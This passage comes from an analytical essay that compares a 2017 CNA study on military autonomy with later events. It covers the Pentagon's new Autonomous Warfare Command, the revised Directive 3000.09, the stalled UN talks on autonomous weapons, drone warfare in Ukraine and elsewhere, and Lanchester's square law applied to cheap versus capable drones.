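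On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's 12th combatant command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own component. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, explains that the command is meant to remedy an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology, which is nearly the same as the first complaint on Ilachinski's list.

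The plan also addresses the separation between designers and planners. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Operators and entrepreneurs would adapt equipment together in short cycles, and front-line units would have more say over the money. Hegseth drew the idea from Ukraine. The services are also creating specialist careers in robotics.

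For now the command is mostly a timetable. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, under Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the work. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes, sets these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and instructions on robotics careers to the services;
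- by 31 December, consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a service;
- by 7 January 2027, send the President a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the Defense Secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying targets worth more than the weapons used on them. The mission statement and the deadlines that Vincent reports don't include testing.

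### The revised directive and the testers

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. Ilachinski had noted that the 2012 version would expire in 2022, so the revision was due regardless of his study. Two pages after repeating his mistake about a ban, he partly corrected it by quoting the clause on senior approval and conceding that the development of lethal autonomous weapons was "not strictly forbidden".

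The 2023 version kept the senior review and the demand for appropriate human judgement. It added a working group to guide programmes through the review and required AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles were already exempt from senior review, and the new version also exempted those that defend unmanned vehicles, provided that they aim only at equipment. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report regularly until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

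The rules still require tests for unanticipated emergent behaviour, but methods for carrying out such tests have developed more slowly. The National Academies (2023) found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon's independent test office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

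Five months later Hegseth cut that office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department and that the cut would save $300 million a year. The services run many tests of their own, but the independent office existed to check their results, and Hegseth reduced it just as he was pressing them to buy autonomous systems faster. Of Ilachinski's four gaps, this is the one where the Pentagon's recent decisions most clearly go in the wrong direction.

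### The ten recommended studies

Ilachinski recommended ten areas for further work, and some of that work had begun before he finished. In December 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced OFFSET, a programme to design and test tactics for swarms of up to 250 robots. Outside researchers took up other topics. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame they ran, set in the Pacific, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

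| Recommended work | What followed |
|---|---|
| Connect the Pentagon with commercial researchers | The Defense Innovation Unit became permanent and grew |
| Build a useful framework for autonomy | The 2023 directive still sorts weapons mainly by the human's role |
| Develop measures of effectiveness and performance | The 2024 test manual gives general guidance, and programmes choose measures to suit the mission |
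| Use agent-based and other unconventional models | DARPA's OFFSET tried out swarm tactics in simulation and in the field |
| Use wargames to develop ways of operating | RAND and others ran games with autonomous forces |
| Create new testing standards | New manual in 2024, large staff cut in 2025 |
| Study how people and machines work together | DARPA's Air Combat Evolution flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 in 2023 and studied pilots' trust |
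| Work out how to fit autonomous systems into the force | Robotics careers and the Autonomous Warfare Command, both still being set up |
| Examine cyber weaknesses | DARPA's GARD programme, begun in 2019, developed defences against deceptive inputs such as altered images |
| Analyse the effects of ethical objections and a possible ban | CNA wrote on human control and arms control, and UN talks produced no ban |

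### The ban that did not come

In 2017 Ilachinski thought a ban on autonomous weapons was possible enough to recommend studying which missions it would rule out. Non-governmental organisations had begun campaigning for a ban in 2013. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject. They held three meetings of experts and created a formal group of government experts in December 2016. Ilachinski could not tell whether the group would produce guidelines, regulations or a complete ban.

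In 2019 the convention's members adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles, among them that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that nearly all the others want. Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but its resolutions don't bind governments either.

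The experts' mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. After a week of negotiation, delegates gave themselves two years on 21 November to draw up rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that these could be binding or optional.

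After 13 years of talks, governments have agreed to draft rules but have not agreed what legal force the rules will have. No ban has constrained American planning, and the countries most able to build these weapons still resist one.

### How much influence did the study have?

The study reached people who advise Congress. Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas (2018) cited it in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* and defined an automated system in nearly the same words as Ilachinski. The shared definition was a small contribution to the common language he thought the Pentagon lacked.

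CNA, Ilachinski's employer, pursued the subject furthest. It created a Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, which lists the study among its publications, along with later reports on human control of weapons, the risks of military AI, arms control and a strategy for the Navy. US Fleet Forces Command asked for another report, on whether unmanned systems could escalate a confrontation at sea. These reports cover several of the topics he recommended, but his study may not have prompted them. CNA says it created the centre because of AI's expected effect on warfare, and the Navy had its own reasons to worry about escalation.

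Ilachinski's influence on the Pentagon's larger decisions is harder to find. The Defense Science Board had already called for faster adoption of autonomy and for testing throughout a system's life, and he cited the board at length. Hegseth credited Ukraine with the thinking behind his new command. The study probably helped spread ideas that were already circulating, but there is no good evidence that it caused Replicator, the revised directive or the procurement reforms.

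## What the study expected on the battlefield, and what the drone wars showed (2020 to 2026)

Ilachinski expected autonomy to keep drones working when an enemy jammed their radio links. He thought a swarm of such drones could attack as one massed guided munition, watch an area as a network that fills its own gaps, or jam enemy electronics from many places at once.

He also saw that drones were spreading. He counted 11 countries with armed drones, eight of which had used them in combat, and noted that Hezbollah and ISIS had begun to put explosives on small ones. He was less prepared for how many there would be. He quoted a Pentagon estimate that China would build more than 41,800 unmanned systems between 2014 and 2023 for about $10.5 billion, or roughly $250,000 each. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 41,800 every eight days, and many of them cost only a few hundred dollars.

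Ilachinski thought Russia lagged behind Western and East Asian countries in the reach and striking power of its drones. In its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia had sent jets and bombers on reconnaissance flights because its drones arrived too late. He noted that it had used more than 16 types of drone for reconnaissance, surveillance and targeting in Ukraine after first invading in 2014. He took that figure from an article about whether Russia was beating the United States in the drone race, a question he did not pursue.

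Ilachinski was right about Russia's lag. In autumn 2022 Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shahed-136 drones from Iran, because it lacked large numbers of any comparable weapon of its own. But he had also written that Russia was poised to become a major exporter of unmanned systems, and in this case it was importing them from a much weaker country.

### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

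The first combat use of a fully autonomous attack drone may have been in Libya, but nobody has proved it. In 2020 government forces with Turkish support drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons, "such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down the retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge into its target. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

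That description fits both a drone that finds its own target and one that flies the last stretch alone after a person has chosen the target. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the first. But the panel offered no evidence of how operators had set the Kargu-2 in these attacks, and did not say that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

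In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It sent old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly without a crew, towards the air defences. When the defenders fired, they gave away their positions to Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli Harop loitering munitions. Pilots on the ground flew the TB2s. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can home in on radars by itself, but it also lets an operator choose a target through its camera. The war was good evidence that a middling power could buy an effective drone force, but it was much weaker evidence about autonomy.

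### Millions of drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine came to rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, usually into the target. By the government's figures, Ukraine produced about 300,000 drones of all kinds in 2023. As of March 2025, its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year.

Drones also came to do most of the damage. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament and officer, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that they caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of destroyed Russian targets, with almost 820,000 hits in 2025 confirmed on video by Ukrainian units. These figures come from a government at war, and the targets include equipment as well as people, so the higher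 percentage doesn't show that drones' share of casualties rose.

Most of these drones still had a pilot. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, gives a detailed account. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the robots remotely. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold, but machines can replace soldiers in a trench while people still make the decisions.

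### Jamming, cables and the last kilometre

Jamming was as serious a problem as Ilachinski had expected. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. In February 2025 they reported that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The causes included jamming, pilots' mistakes and faulty equipment.

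A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise, and it works best close to the thing it protects. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a tank carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the jammer's signal will be 10,000 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends to attack.

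One way to avoid radio jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and a clear picture back. Russia began using these drones in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres in 2025. Ilachinski had presented autonomy as the way to keep working under jamming, but a fibre-optic drone does so without AI, and the pilot stays in control until impact.

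Terminal guidance comes closer to what Ilachinski had in mind. At the CSIS event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Bondar explained that engineers attach a small module to an ordinary FPV drone, sometimes just a camera and a chip. The pilot flies towards the target by radio, finds it on the screen and locks on. The software then follows the target from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. According to her paper, the distance at which the software can recognise a target grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

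The same paper gives hit rates for drones with and without autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance. If each drone independently hits with probability *p*, an attacker needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit.

| | Hit rate (*p*) | Drones per hit (1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous navigation | 10 to 20% | 5 to 10 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | 1.25 to 1.4 |

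This agrees with Bondar's statement that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. She also wrote that the software made strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but her figures work out to 3.5 to 8 times.

The true gain was probably smaller than eightfold. The figures appear in a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial, and the manufacturers want to sell the modules. A strike could also count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. RUSI's estimate implies that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary FPV drones reached their targets, so a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be about two to four times as high. Even at the bottom of that range, a module would lower the cost per hit if it raised the price of a drone by less than three quarters.

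The software also had limits. Around mid-2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that these drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its production that year. In Breaking Defense's *Air Warfare* (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which does not follow from its figures. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the fleet stays the same size, the number of hits rises to 2.5 times the original.

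### Very few real swarms

Drones form a swarm in Ilachinski's sense only if they coordinate with each other, however many are in the air. He suggested that a swarm needs more than ten. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the use of the word for any large Shahed attack. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys against Ukraine in one night in September 2025, but a basic Shahed flies to coordinates set before launch, regardless of what the other drones do.

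Ukraine didn't use a swarm either when it attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Its security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near several airfields. According to Zelenskyy, each drone had its own pilot. Software could take over if a drone lost its signal, but the attack still needed as many pilots as drones, which is the O(*n*) problem Ilachinski had described.

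The best-documented combat use of cooperating drones is much smaller. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Ukrainian unit that used software from the company Swarmer. An officer said the unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. In a typical attack, one drone scouted and two carried bombs. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones then coordinated which would strike and when. The officer said three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine. The company had tested the software with up to 25 drones, but that doesn't show that a group of that size would survive jamming and enemy fire.

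That was already an advance on March 2025, when Bondar found only small-scale experiments with swarming. In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* described a newer system with a more modest purpose, in which groups of drones carry cargo to the front without satellite navigation. An operator marks an area on a map, software plots a route for each drone to avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control of each in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries within a month.

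This solves part of the control problem through central planning, the opposite of a leaderless flock. The ministry calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, but it also says they rely on secure communications to navigate. Flying without satellite navigation protects them from one kind of jamming, but an enemy can still attack the radio link.

Drones have taken over surveillance more completely than any other job Ilachinski gave to swarms, though they do it without swarming. People fly reconnaissance drones over the front and share what they find through systems such as Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield map. If Russia shoots down a drone, a soldier launches another. Most jamming comes from equipment on the ground or on vehicles, and there is no well-documented case of a swarm being used for jamming.

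### Autonomous or automated?

Bondar used a definition of autonomy close to Ilachinski's and concluded in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Some of the same weapons are classified differently under the Pentagon's categories.

| System | What the software does | Who chooses the target | By Ilachinski's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Keeps the drone stable | Pilot | Automated at most |
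| Basic Shahed | Flies to set coordinates | Planner, before launch | Automated |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Follows a locked target | Pilot | Automated |
| Swarmer's groups | Divide up the attack | People set the target area and authorise the strike | Partly autonomous |
| V2U | Reportedly searches for and selects targets | Reportedly the software | Probably automated |

Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. If so, the V2U, like the Harpy, is probably fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but only automated by Ilachinski's. Swarmer's drones divide an attack among themselves and adjust their plan to each other and to events, which can take more intelligence than selecting a target. They may therefore be nearer to Ilachinski's idea of autonomy, although people keep more control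 over them.

More recent accounts suggest that pilots are doing less. In *Found It, Hit It*, an article for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko that AI could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square round it before the pilot had noticed it. The full headline adds "already without an operator". The pilot in the soldier's account still makes the decision, but has little basis for disagreeing with the software if they can't see the target.

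Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that drones will need little or no human involvement by 2027, Euromaidan Press reported. Zelenskyy has similarly warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). Both men have reason to stress the danger, since Ukraine wants its allies' money and technology. But going from marking targets to attacking them without approval is a small technical step, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to take it.

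### Many cheap drones or a few good ones?

Ilachinski left open whether armed forces should buy many simple, disposable vehicles or a few complex ones. He quoted the analyst Martin Libicki, who had predicted in 1995 that large, complex weapons would have to yield to "the small and the many". But he doubted that a swarm would always be cheaper than the single robot it replaced, because the total cost also includes training, maintenance and operators.

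The best-known mathematical argument for numbers is the square law of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War. Suppose that *A* aircraft fight *B* aircraft, and that each one destroys enemies at a constant rate, *a* for the first side and *b* for the second. Each side then loses aircraft in proportion to the number shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

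It follows that *aA*<sup>2</sup> − *bB*<sup>2</sup> stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* applies the law to 300 aircraft, each nine times as effective as any of its 950 cheaper opponents. The better force scores 9 × 300<sup>2</sup> = 810,000 and the cheaper one 950<sup>2</sup> = 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference between the scores.

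*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), advises the US military to look for ways to use AI in support of mass. The RAND researchers think a ninefold advantage, which they take from the German Me 262 jet against the American P-51 Mustang in the Second World War, is about as large a lead as anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft from 1945 is thin evidence for that limit.

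ScienceBlog wrongly says that the superior jets in the example kill nine enemies for every jet they lose. If that held throughout the battle, the better side would destroy all 950 opponents and lose about 106 jets. Under the square law, the exchange is nine to one only when the two sides are equal in number. With 300 against 950, it starts at 2.8 to one and gets worse for the better side as its numbers fall.

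Under the law, if two sides spend the same amount and one buys aircraft that cost 1/*r* as much, it gets *r* times as many and wins if *r*<sup>2</sup> is greater than the other side's advantage in quality. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so the J-20 would have to be more than 22 times as effective to win. The saving comes partly from leaving out the pilot, because a robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat or training flights and can be stored like a missile. The saving would shrink if the other side removed its pilots too.

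The law also makes strong assumptions. It treats all the aircraft on one side as identical, and assumes that each can fire at any enemy, switches targets as soon as it destroys one, and kills at the same rate until the end. It also assumes that none of them hides, retreats, runs out of ammunition or changes tactics. *Drones and the changing character of war*, from the US Army War College, notes that the equations assume continuous fire, and that concentrating a force stops helping once there is no room for another unit to move and shoot.

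Ilachinski built his combat models, ISAAC and EINSTein, to avoid these assumptions. Their simulated soldiers have positions and see only what is nearby, so a smaller force can sometimes win by surrounding part of a larger one or by breaking off at the right moment. In the 2017 study he argued that equations for a whole system need so many simplifications that they may describe its behaviour without explaining it. He pointed out that researchers had learned much of what they know about traffic jams by simulating individual cars rather than treating traffic as a fluid. He could have simulated many cheap drones against a few good ones the same way, but left that to later work.

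Ukraine's FPV drones break the law's assumptions in another way. Most of them explode on the target and can't attack again, so they behave more like ammunition than like aircraft in a dogfight. If *N* drones attack separately, each with hit rate *p*, the expected number of hits is *Np*, so doubling the hit rate is worth as much as doubling the number of drones. Good software therefore matters more, relative to numbers, than it does under Lanchester's law.

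Numbers matter more when the drones arrive together. If a defender can shoot down 40 drones in one raid, 10 out of 50 get through, but 60 out of 100 do, so twice as many attackers do six times the damage. Russia exploits this effect with large raids of Shahed drones that don't cooperate with each other.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran tested both expensive aircraft and cheap drones. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and dominated the skies with traditional airpower. That didn't stop Iran, the weaker country, from launching over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in 39 days and destroying or damaging at least eight American aircraft. Because Iran used both drones and missiles, it's hard to say how much of the damage the cheap drones caused.

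Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that large numbers of expendable drones, each just good enough for its part of the mission, could help the United States against an opponent with bigger forces. Both price and the supply of pilots limit those numbers. Ukraine turned to robots because it was short of soldiers, but even a $500 drone occupies a trained pilot while it flies. Terminal guidance eases the shortage a little, since CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day. To fly hundreds of drones at once without hundreds of pilots, an army would need the kind of swarm that neither Russia nor Ukraine is known to have used in combat.
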